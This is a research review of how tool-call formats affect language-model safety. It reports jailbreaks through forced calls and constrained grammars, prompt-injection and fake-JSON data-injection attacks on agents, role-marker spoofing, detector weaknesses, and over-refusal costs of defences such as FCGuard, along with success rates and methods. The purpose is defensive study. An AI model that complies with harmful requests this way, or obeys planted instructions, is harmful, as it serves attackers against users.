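Wu and colleagues ran 50 harmful requests through six models, using forced calls. An attack succeeded if any of up to five attempts produced harmful content in the call's arguments, with GPT-4 as the judge. For three of the models, they then moved the same content into ordinary chat, and separately made the call optional:

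| Model | Forced call | Same content in chat | Optional call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 4% | 32% |

Letting the model choose whether to call a tool eliminated more than half of the successful attacks in every case, and nearly all of them for GPT-4o. But Claude and Gemini still complied with about a third of the requests, far more than in chat. Forced tool calls were therefore only part of the problem, which fits the later finding that models refuse less often when they can see tools, even if they can answer in prose.

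The comparison with chat is harder to interpret than the comparison with optional calls. Text written as a tool description may look odd in a user's message. Gemini's service also had a separate safety filter, which blocked about a third of the chat requests in two other attacks but none of the function calls. The filter may explain some of Gemini's apparent caution in chat.

These models are now old, but constrained decoding has also defeated refusals in newer ones. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and reports attack success rates of 94.3% to 99.5% against leading ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks used specially written grammars and also disguised the requests, so the success rates reflect both models' failure to recognise harmful requests and their inability to refuse them.

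Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) isolate the effect of the constraint better in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*. They sent the same openly malicious coding requests to ten models with and without an ordinary programming-language grammar, so only the permitted output changed. With the grammar, the average share of responses that a judge model rated harmful rose from 22.0% to 67.4% in the five models accessed through commercial services, and from 54.9% to 81.8% in the five the researchers ran themselves. On a stricter measure, whether the code did what was requested, the averages rose from 11.0% to 36.6% and from 36.6% to 54.6%, respectively.

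GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini responded harmfully to about half of the requests, less often than the other commercial models did. They often wrote `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, which amounts to a refusal. They can refuse this way only if the grammar permits an empty statement.

### Constraint and syntax are different things

The effect of a constraint doesn't depend on JSON, as the results with a code grammar show, and JSON calls can also be unconstrained. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts Claude to inputs matching a tool's schema. Developers switch it on for each tool. Without such a constraint, Claude can produce malformed inputs, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. The strict setting restricts only the inputs of a call, so Claude can still decline in text unless the developer also forces the call.

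Native JSON calls may be generated under a grammar that blocks some tokens, while prompted XML and Python calls usually are not. If an agent refused less often with JSON, the cause could therefore be the blocked tokens rather than the notation. Several open-source programs for running models accept arbitrary grammars, so researchers could test JSON and XML with and without a grammar, keeping tool calls optional throughout. If refusal rates still differed between unconstrained JSON and unconstrained XML, blocked tokens could not be the cause, though the model's familiarity with each notation might be.

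Forcing a model to call a tool can also stop it from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 60% in free text but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it filled in the call's arguments without first working through the problem. It solved 57% when the call was optional, but it used the tool on only eight problems, so that result mostly reflects free-text answers.

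In a separate comparison, Fan asked models to write the reasoning itself in a structured format. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 28 percentage points whether the format was JSON or XML, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's barely fell with either. The weaker models recovered most of the loss when they could reason first and format afterwards.

Fan measured accuracy, not safety, and a format that lowers one could raise the other. An agent that can't reason before a call might miss signs that a request is harmful, but it might also carry out the harmful task badly. A model that reasons in a separate stage before its answer may avoid both problems.

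### Ways to leave room for a refusal

Making calls optional is the simplest remedy, but it makes the software less predictable. Wu and colleagues note that developers may need more precise prompts to get the calls they want. A model may rarely use an optional tool, as when GPT-4o-mini made eight calls in 100 problems.

A second remedy keeps the schema but lets the model refuse without following it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a separate `refusal` value, which the model can return instead of an answer that fits the schema. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns developers that a safety refusal may not match their schema. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes a similar signal, which reports a refusal as the reason Claude stopped writing. The harness has to recognize these signals, because if it treats a refusal as a formatting error and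 tries again, it gives the model another chance to comply with the request it refused.

Developers who write their own grammar can build the exit into it, for instance by allowing this output alongside the thermostat command:

```json
{"action": "decline", "reason": "The request is unsafe."}
```

Wu and colleagues told models to check whether a function was harmful and, if so, to put an apology in its argument. When this instruction came at the end of the tool description, attack success fell from 98% to 0% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 86% to 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When it was in the user's message instead, GPT-4o still complied with 50% of the harmful requests. The instruction both reminded models to check and gave them a way to decline, so the test can't show which mattered more. The test also included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether models with an easy way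 to decline would refuse them too often.

Training can teach a model to decline within a format. Zhang, Lu and Li trained three models to prefer unrelated, harmless code over malicious code when a grammar ruled out a written refusal. They compared this with ordinary training on written refusals. With the grammar in force, the average rates of harmful responses were:

| Model | Original | Trained on written refusals | Also trained on harmless code |
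|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Ordinary refusal training carried over poorly to constrained output, especially in the coding model. Training on harmless code worked in all three models, but its effect on ordinary programming tests varied. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 6.8 in LLaMA3-8B, but rose by 2.2 in Qwen2.5-7B. Another drawback is that users receive irrelevant code without being told that the model has declined.

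The last option is a check before the call. FCGuard, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, propose, is an instruction in the system prompt. It tells the model to examine the whole interaction, including tool definitions and results, and to refuse if it finds malicious intent. Liu and colleagues tested it against Wu and colleagues' attack and a newer one of their own that can run over several turns. The attack success rates were:

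| Model | 2024 attack: no guard | 2024 attack: FCGuard | 2026 attack: no guard | 2026 attack: FCGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 4% | 100% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 44% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

FCGuard nearly or completely stopped both attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and worked well on Gemini 3 Flash. The other three models remained vulnerable to the newer attack. The check relies on the model under attack, so it can only be as good as that model's judgement.

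It also made models refuse more harmless requests. On AgentHarm's 176 harmless tasks, GPT-5.4's refusal rate rose from 10.23% (18 tasks) to 22.73% (40 tasks), and its average score fell from 74.01% to 64.15%. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from zero to 7.39% (13 tasks), though it gained much less protection. On 258 simpler function-calling tasks, refusals rose from zero to 5.43% for GPT-5.4 and 0.78% for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues measured these effects on harmless tasks for only two of the six models.

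A separate model can do the checking instead, but it has to be given the right material. When Liu and colleagues used a smaller model to screen inputs for attempts to bypass safety rules, the newer attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 98% to 96%. When calls are compulsory, a separate check has one advantage over an instruction like FCGuard, which is that the harness can act on the verdict before it forces a call, as SafeKeep does by blocking the tools. A model that reaches the same verdict during a forced call may have no valid way to express it.

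## Does the format of tool results change how often agents follow planted instructions?

In two studies, models followed planted instructions less often when the instructions were in structured text than when they were in plain text. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this for tool results in JSON and YAML, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found it for web pages. But structure protects much less when an attacker plants false information instead of an instruction. Six leading models accepted false data planted in JSON results in 31% to 43% of tests, because the planted text imitated the structure around it.

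### How structure could help

An agent reads the user's request and the tool results as one stream of text. To resist prompt injection, it has to work out which parts are requests to carry out and which are just material to work with. Suppose a user asks an agent to list Friday's appointments. A calendar tool could return an entry as prose:

```
Team lunch is on Friday 12 June at 12:30 in the canteen.
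Ana is organising it. Please tell Ana if you can't come.
```

Or it could return the same entry as JSON:

```json
{
  "title": "Team lunch",
  "start": "2026-06-12T12:30",
  "location": "Canteen",
  "organiser": "Ana",
  "notes": "Please tell Ana if you can't come."
}
```

The last sentence is an instruction, but Ana wrote it for her guests, so the agent should report it rather than email Ana. In the prose version, the agent can tell this only from the sentence's meaning. In the JSON version, the sentence is in a field called `notes`, and quotation marks show where it begins and ends. The field names also hint at who controls each value. The calendar service normally fills in `organiser`, while anyone who creates an event can write anything in `notes`.

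A program that parses this entry can't confuse the contents of `notes` with another field, but a language model can, because it has only learned from examples what quotation marks and field names usually mean. JSON could therefore make the boundary between fields easier for a model to notice, but it can't guarantee that the model will keep them separate.

### Plain text and structured text compared

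Mou and colleagues used language models to build 28 simulated applications, such as a hospital billing system and a railway booking service, with 512 tools in total. Agents worked on 87 harmless tasks that averaged about 16 steps. For each task, an automated attacker looked for a text field that an outsider could edit and the agent would later read, and inserted an instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for. Programs then checked the final state of the application to see whether the agent had obeyed. The main tests covered seven models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

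In a separate comparison, the researchers changed only the format of the tool results. Attacks succeeded substantially more often with free-form text than with JSON or YAML. The researchers suggest that free-form text lacks clear boundaries, so a model more readily treats planted text as an instruction, while explicit syntax partly isolates the planted text. The comparison can't rule out other explanations.

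Some of the apparent effect of format could come from the position of the planted instruction. In another of their tests, instructions in the last editable field of a tool result succeeded more often than those placed earlier, and converting a result to free text may move the planted instruction closer to the end.

The effect of format may also vary with the wording of the attack. In the main tests, the success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.18% for the least effective of six styles of attack to 59.14% for the most effective. A test that used only the weakest style would show almost no benefit from JSON, because the success rate could hardly fall any further.

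Khodayari and colleagues studied instructions that people had already planted on real websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with two catalogues of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70% were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata.

The researchers then picked 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each one. Every model received each page in four forms: plain text with the markup removed, HTML, the raw response from the server, and a snapshot generated from the page as a browser renders it. An attack succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page. Across the 5,200 runs, the results were:

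| Form of the page | Followed the planted instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers warn against reading the low rates for HTML and raw responses as resistance to attack. In these formats, many pages were too long for a model to take in, so it failed before producing a usable answer. But these failures don't seem to explain the whole gap, because excluding them raises the attack success rate to only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

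The small models failed most often and were also the easiest to attack, so the ten larger models give a cleaner comparison. Judging from the published rates, the larger models followed the planted instruction in about 27 of 1,000 runs with plain text and about 4 of 3,000 runs with the other three forms. Only 459 of their 4,000 runs ended in an error, too few to account for the difference.

A more serious problem is that the four forms don't contain the same information. HTML can show that a sentence is in a comment or hidden from visitors by the page's styling, which gives a model a good reason to distrust it. The quotation marks in a JSON result don't provide that evidence. Some forms may also omit the planted instruction. For example, a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out hidden text, and an instruction in the response headers would normally appear only in the raw response. A model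 could then appear to resist the attack only because it never saw the instruction. Plain text may also omit some instructions, in which case 3.9% would be an underestimate.

The models also had no tools and only wrote summaries. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing markup from web pages makes planted instructions more effective, but weaker evidence about JSON tool results. Mou and colleagues' comparison is more relevant because it used agents with tools.

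These findings don't contradict Pan and colleagues. Their SafeKeep safeguard flattens the tool definitions, not the tool results, before the model judges whether a request is safe. A definition normally comes from the developer, so the model doesn't need help separating trusted from untrusted text within it, whereas a tool result often contains both.

### Planting false data

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. Suppose someone edits the notes in the calendar entry so that the agent misreads lunch as starting at three o'clock. The agent would still list Friday's appointments, as the user asked, but with the wrong time for lunch.

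In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish planted data from ordinary prompt injection, which works if the model treats data as a command. Planted data works if the model mistakes something an outsider wrote for something the tool itself reported, such as an email's sender or a file's identifier. The researchers showed that three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, could mistake a stranger's comment on a software project for one from a maintainer and run the commands in it.

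The researchers asked six models simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. The attacker controlled only one field, but the planted text imitated JSON punctuation so that part of it looked like a separate record. Without an attack, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the questions about JSON results correctly. Under attack, the models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 43.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. The rates were 34.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 41.8% for GPT-5.2.

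JSON's escaping is supposed to prevent this kind of confusion. The tool puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a field, and a parser always reads the escaped mark as text, but the models often treated it as a real boundary. The attack still succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases with several substitutes for the real punctuation, including some that no JSON parser would accept.

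Whether the fake record was complete mattered more. Across the six models, complete records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, while loose fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%. The models evidently use structure to interpret results, which supports the idea that structure could help them recognise planted instructions but also explains why fake structure can mislead them.

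Choi and colleagues then tested both kinds of attack on a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, after changing the tool results from YAML to JSON. The agent obeyed only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions but fell for 49.1% of 108 attacks with false data, so a test that used only planted instructions would have made it look almost perfectly secure. The two sets of attacks had different aims, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

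These results don't show that JSON is more dangerous than prose, because the researchers didn't run the same cases in prose. Attackers might find prose easier to exploit, since they wouldn't have to imitate JSON punctuation. The attack on coding agents also worked when GitHub's command-line tool returned comments as plain text.

As a defence, the researchers added a random suffix to each field name, so that `start` might become `start_k4m9qz`, and told the models to trust only fields with the right suffix. Attack success in the question-answering test fell to between 0% and 3.0%. Attacks that used the correct suffix did no better, so the secrecy of the suffix may not be the main reason for the drop. The added instruction may have made the models more careful in general.

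In the AgentDojo agent, random suffixes lowered the success rate of false-data attacks only from 49.1% to 28.7%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, for example when it added up all the transactions in an account. The defence slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed, from 86.5% to 83.3%.

Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields also cut attack success on JSON to 3.0% or less in the question-answering test. But it damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths, and accuracy without an attack fell to between 67.9% and 72.3%.

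### When style outweighs the label

Harnesses also separate instructions from data by labelling each part of the prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that the style of the text often influences models more than these labels do.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They used the same web passages under every role label, so the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled messages from real users as tool results. In four open-weight models, the probe gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and less than 20% of being a tool result.

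This confusion predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the planted request the same and changed the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the request registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The study didn't compare JSON with prose, but a model might similarly treat a planted sentence that sounds like a user's request as one, even when it appears in quotation marks.

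Placing untrusted text in a tool result can even make models easier to manipulate. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, with seven models acting as judges. The models marked maths answers, rated responses from 1 to 10, or chose the better of two responses. The text to be judged appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a made-up tool call. Other models searched for text that would win an undeserved good verdict, with the same number of attempts against each placement.

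In 29 of 60 comparisons, attacks succeeded measurably more often when the planted text was in a tool result than when it was in the user's message. They succeeded less often in one, and the other 30 showed no clear difference. The effect was largest for maths answers, where moving the answer from the user's message to a tool result raised the success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 43% to 91%. With a warning not to trust the answer, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2% of the time when the answer was in the user's message and 63% of the time when it was in a tool result.

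Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to treat tool results as accurate because they usually are. The successful attacks fit this explanation, since many included a claim that the answer had already passed a check. Such a claim is closer to false data than to an instruction, so a model might accept it in a tool result but still ignore a command there.

The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that putting tool results in separate messages protects agents from planted instructions, which is one possible reason why Zhan and colleagues' agent resisted injection better with native calls than with prompted ones. The judges also mostly ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate with tool results was 27%, compared with 97% in the main experiment.

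### Escaping role markers

Some attacks imitate the markers that separate system, user and assistant text, so that planted text looks like a new message from someone with more authority. A harness can try to disable the fake markers by escaping them. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested this with Handlebars, a common tool for building prompts from templates with slots for outside text, such as a document or a customer's message. Handlebars can insert the text unchanged or escape it as web pages require.

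Escaping for web pages replaces angle brackets with codes but leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs alone. It therefore breaks imitation markers made of angle brackets and has no effect on markers such as a role name followed by a colon. Rashidi tested seven styles of attack, including one without any markers, in 16 scenarios. Some attacks tried to make the model abandon its task, and others tried to make it reveal a secret. The success rates over 5,760 trials, which included a small number without an attack, were:

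| Model | Abandoned task: raw | Abandoned task: escaped | Revealed secret: raw | Revealed secret: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered much more than escaping. Escaping lowered the attack success rate by at most 14 percentage points, while the four models' rates ranged from 0% to 97% on the same raw attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini usually abandoned their task even when the planted instruction had no markers around it, so breaking the markers could do little to stop the attacks.

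The averages also hide large differences between styles of marker. In GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate from 56% to 12% for one style with angle brackets, but the rate stayed at 100% for markers that end in a colon. These figures come from only 16 scenarios, each run three times with the same prompt, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message, in which the imitation markers were ordinary text. Some software for running models locally converts such markers into the special tokens that separate messages. With that software, raw text would probably be more dangerous and escaping more useful.

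Escaping helped against some of Rashidi's attacks, but escaped quotation marks often failed to stop false data in Choi and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that escaping for web pages replaces the angle bracket, while JSON escaping keeps the quotation mark and adds a backslash. The studies also used different models and attacks, so this explanation remains untested.

### Enforcing structure with software

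Structured tool results should protect an agent better if software checks their structure before the agent reads them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes using a model to extract only the data the agent needs, in a required format. If the agent needs the time of a team lunch, a sentence of instructions would be filtered out because it isn't a time. The method also checks whether the data makes logical sense, but a false time, such as three o'clock, could pass both checks.

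*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) compares JSON validation with a stronger defence, in which a second agent receives summaries instead of the original content. The test used 649 attacks that had all succeeded against an unprotected agent. With JSON validation alone, 92 of them (14.18%) still succeeded. This defence was weakest against attempts to steal data, of which 28.3% succeeded. With two agents and no JSON, only 2 attacks succeeded, and with both defences none did.

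The drop from 100% to 14.18% probably overstates the benefit of JSON. The researchers kept only attacks that had already worked, and some of these might have failed on a second attempt without any defence. The two-agent result has the same problem, but the researchers tested both defences on the same attacks, so the comparison between them is more reliable. That comparison suggests that keeping untrusted text away from the agent that acts is much more effective than putting the text into JSON.

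### Format also affects injection detectors

Some harnesses use a detector, usually a small classifier, to screen each tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. Detectors can mistake the format of a harmless result for a sign of an attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on tool results from AgentDojo, which uses YAML, and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that uses JSON. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible attack score to a short confirmation that a password had been updated.

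PIGuard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo results fell from 20.0% to 6.7% when it received only the values, without the YAML field names. It still caught about three-quarters of the injected results. Even 6.7% is high for an agent that reads many results during a task, because each false alarm can stop the task.

Liu therefore also measured how many attacks each detector caught when its threshold allowed only 1% of harmless results to trigger an alarm. PIGuard caught 3.0% of the injected AgentDojo results at this setting, even without the field names. Removing the names had lowered the suspicion scores of harmless results overall, but most attacks still didn't score above the highest-scoring harmless results.

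The label on a result can have a similar effect. Sheltron, another detector, accepts a label for the source of the text. When Liu labelled the results "other", Sheltron wrongly flagged 28.6% of the harmless ones in AgentDojo and 85.6% in τ-bench. Labelling them as tool results cut these false-positive rates to 10.6% and 4.4%, respectively. But with the threshold set for 1% false positives, Sheltron caught fewer AgentDojo attacks with the more accurate label (20.1%, down from 30.3%) and slightly more τ-bench attacks (95.2%, up from 92.3%).

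The best detector in the study, however, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of the τ-bench attacks at the same 1% setting. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, attacks and subject matter, so comparing their detection rates can't show whether YAML or JSON is easier to screen.

All of these tests used planted instructions. Choi and colleagues also added Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a detector trained to recognise instructions, to their AgentDojo agent. It flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 attacks with false data, because the false data contained no commands and looked like an ordinary part of the tool result.

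## Does training data explain why format matters?

Training data may explain why format matters, but the best evidence comes from chat formats, not tool formats. Models seem to tie what they learn to the format in which they learned it. When researchers trained a chat model on harmless maths problems, it became less safe, and it was usually least safe when the test used the same format as the training. There is less evidence from agents, and it is more mixed. In one set of experiments, agents kept 84% of their safety gains after further training to be helpful.

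The proposed explanation is that developers teach refusals mostly in ordinary conversation, while tool schemas appear mostly in training examples where the right answer is a call. A schema could then become a cue to act, whatever the request. This would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that nonsense schemas weakened the harm signal about as much as real ones did, since a schema wouldn't have to make sense to work as a cue. It would also fit the finding that Qwen3-8B almost always began a call when its prompt explained how to write one, even with no tools defined.

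For the explanation to hold, models must learn refusals that depend on format, and their tool-use data must contain few refusals.

### Refusals that depend on the chat template

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models and found that refusals weakened in all of them when prompts lacked the chat markers used in training. In three, replacing the markers with those of another chat format had little effect on refusals. Those three may have needed the prompt to look like a conversation, but not to contain their exact markers.

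Refusals can also weaken inside a familiar format. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, gave Llama-2-7B-chat further training, known as fine-tuning, on school maths problems. They trained separate copies with different prompt templates and then tested each copy with each template. The test had 400 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of requests that got the most harmful rating, averaged over three training runs:

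| Template used in training | Tested with plain chat | Tested with chat plus instruction wording | Tested with chat plus safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maths training | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Chat plus instruction wording | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Chat plus safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

The models can be compared fairly within each column, because the test prompt stays the same. In all three columns, the least safe model is the one trained with the template used in the test. In the last column, training with the safety prompt raised harmful answers from 0% to 18.08%, even though that prompt tells the model to be safe. Training without it raised them to only about 1%.

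Lyu and colleagues also tried two other safety prompts. For four of the five test templates, the model trained on the same template gave harmful answers most often. The exception was plain chat, where models trained with the two extra prompts gave harmful answers to 12.42% and 19.17% of requests, compared with 11.00% for the model trained on plain chat.

A mismatch doesn't guarantee safety, though. The model trained on plain chat did worse with the instruction wording (20.50%) than with its own template (11.00%). The researchers recommend training without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. Some of the benefit must come from what the prompt says. Adding the safety prompt only at test time slightly reduced the share of maths problems the model solved, to 30.00% from the 33.39% it solved when trained and tested on plain chat.

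Jiang and colleagues found that departing from the training format weakened refusals, while Lyu and colleagues found that it often preserved them. The two results are consistent if a model ties each behaviour to the format in which it learned that behaviour. The models in *ChatBug* had learned to refuse in the chat format, so they refused less outside it. In Lyu and colleagues' study, a model learned to comply by training on maths problems in one template, and its refusals weakened most in that template.

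The second case is more like tool use. A dataset of harmless function calls resembles a dataset of harmless maths problems, because every example in both shows the model doing what the user asked in one format.

### The same effect in distillation

A 2026 study extends this work to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three student models on a standard set of harmless instructions. They presented the instructions either in the model's own chat template or as raw text without chat markers. All the tests used the chat template. The percentages of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks were:

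| Student model | HarmBench: original | HarmBench: raw text | HarmBench: chat | SORRY-Bench: original | SORRY-Bench: raw text | SORRY-Bench: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |

Training in the chat template produced a less safe model than training on raw text in all six comparisons. Raw text training still more than doubled Llama's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench. When the researchers mixed the two formats, harmful answers generally became more common as the share of chat examples rose. Chat training also moved the students' refusal direction further from where it started and made harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate along it.

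This doesn't show that chat markers themselves make models less safe. Every test used the chat template, so the students trained in chat were also the ones whose training format matched the test format. The least safe pairings in Lyu and colleagues' work also had matching formats. Testing the same students on raw text would show whether the chat template or the match was responsible.

The students trained in chat also learned more. Llama scored 29.03 with chat training and 24.75 with raw text on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Training on raw text may simply have changed the model's behaviour in chat less, in both good and bad ways. Budathoki and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing to a Llama model that had ordinary fine-tuning in chat. It scored higher on overlap (29.10) than the model distilled on raw text, but gave fewer harmful answers on HarmBench (22.50%).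 The two models differ in training method as well as template, so the comparison doesn't rule out the explanation.

They also conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their results don't clearly support this. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose by 27.57 points when student and teacher both used the chat template, and by 17.63 when both used raw text. It rose by 1.26 points when only the student used the chat template, and fell by 0.74 when only the teacher did. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose by 35.32 points when both used the chat template and by no more than 3.14 in the other three conditions. The large increases all occurred when student and teacher used the same format. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher that uses a different format, and so keeps more of its old behaviour.

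None of these experiments included tools. Their results make it plausible that harmless examples in a tool format could weaken refusals in that format, but a tool schema differs from a chat marker in length, content and purpose.

### How often do models see refusals with tools?

The usual ways of building agent data favour examples in which the agent acts. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes how Meta removed synthetic training runs in which the agent failed to reach its goal. Meta also took runs from a larger model and kept only those that scored above a threshold. A refusal would normally fail such filters, so developers have to add refusals deliberately. Meta added separate examples of agents declining harmful requests and ignoring planted instructions.

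The published counts for *K2-Horizon* give a rough idea of the proportions. Its developers converted 30 public datasets into about 16.6 million training examples. Two of the datasets are about safety and supply 175,491 examples, about 1% of the total. About 940,000 more come from datasets for agents, software engineering and search. The counts don't show how many examples contain a refusal or how many of the safety examples involve tools, and they leave out the developers' own synthetic data. The middle stage of training alone drew on sources with 13.8 million examples that include tools.

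Flaws in this kind of data can change how a model calls tools. In early versions of the K2-Horizon data, agents used undeclared tools, and some tool names didn't match their definitions. The developers report that the resulting model often made up tool calls. This is evidence that models pick up calling habits from their examples, but not about refusals.

More direct evidence comes from research on training agents to be more capable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reviews two such papers from 2025. Zhan et al., in a separate paper from *InjecAgent*, found that training search agents to be helpful can make them less safe even without malicious data. Hahm et al. found something similar for training meant to improve agents' general abilities. Both papers define safety in terms of harmful requests. As Plaut describes them, neither result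 separates the effect of a tool format from the effect of learning to act.

### Evidence that safety can last

Plaut expected to find the same pattern but didn't. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't specify the new amount. A safe agent would check the medical records first.

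Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of attempts at the same task, making the better-scoring attempt more likely. Some versions of the training favored safer attempts, and others favored more helpful ones. Plaut used half the tasks for training and half for testing, with three different splits. Two other models scored the attempts, and each trained model was graded by the one whose scores it hadn't trained on.

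The main measure was the share of the safety gain that survived a second round of training for helpfulness:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the average safety score, from 0 to 3. Suppose a model scores 1 after helpfulness training alone, 2 after safety training alone and 1.84 after both. Its persistence is (1.84 − 1) / (2 − 1), or 84%, the figure Plaut reports for the experiments as a whole.

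This counts against a strong version of the training-data explanation. Both rounds of training used the same simulated tools and the same kind of task. If examples of helpful action in a tool format easily erased caution in that format, the second round should have undone much more of the first round's effect.

The finding is weaker evidence about refusals. The safe choice in ToolEmu is often to look something up or offer the user options, which an agent can do while still scoring well on helpfulness. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so rewarding helpfulness didn't directly punish caution. But when a request is harmful, the safe agent has to give up on the task. The training method also penalised the model for moving too far from its safety-trained version, which would help the safety gains last. Plaut presents the finding as adding to earlier work,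 not contradicting it.

The models' behaviour before this training fits the explanation better. All four had already received safety training from their developers, yet they scored poorly on safety in ToolEmu, as did 15 other open-weight models. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. They became much safer once Plaut trained them on safety with tools, which suggests that they had lacked practice in that setting. But the earlier training may also have covered different risks, since few chatbots need to learn to check a medical record before changing a dose.

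### Teaching refusals with tools

If models lack examples of refusing with tools, the obvious remedy is to supply them. Xie and colleagues built the ToolSafety dataset for this purpose. It has 14,290 examples, and each ends in a safe response:

| Type of example | Number | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 5,668 | The user's request |
| Indirect harm | 4,311 | A tool result, after a harmless request |
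| Several steps | 4,311 | The last tool result in a chain of calls |

The researchers started with 10,088 tools from three public datasets and kept the 2,441 whose inputs or outputs could contain something harmful, which excluded tools such as a currency converter. GPT-4o played the user, the agent and the tools in 14,068 draft examples, and later discarded 4,069 of them. The researchers checked 200 of the accepted examples by hand and found all 200 valid.

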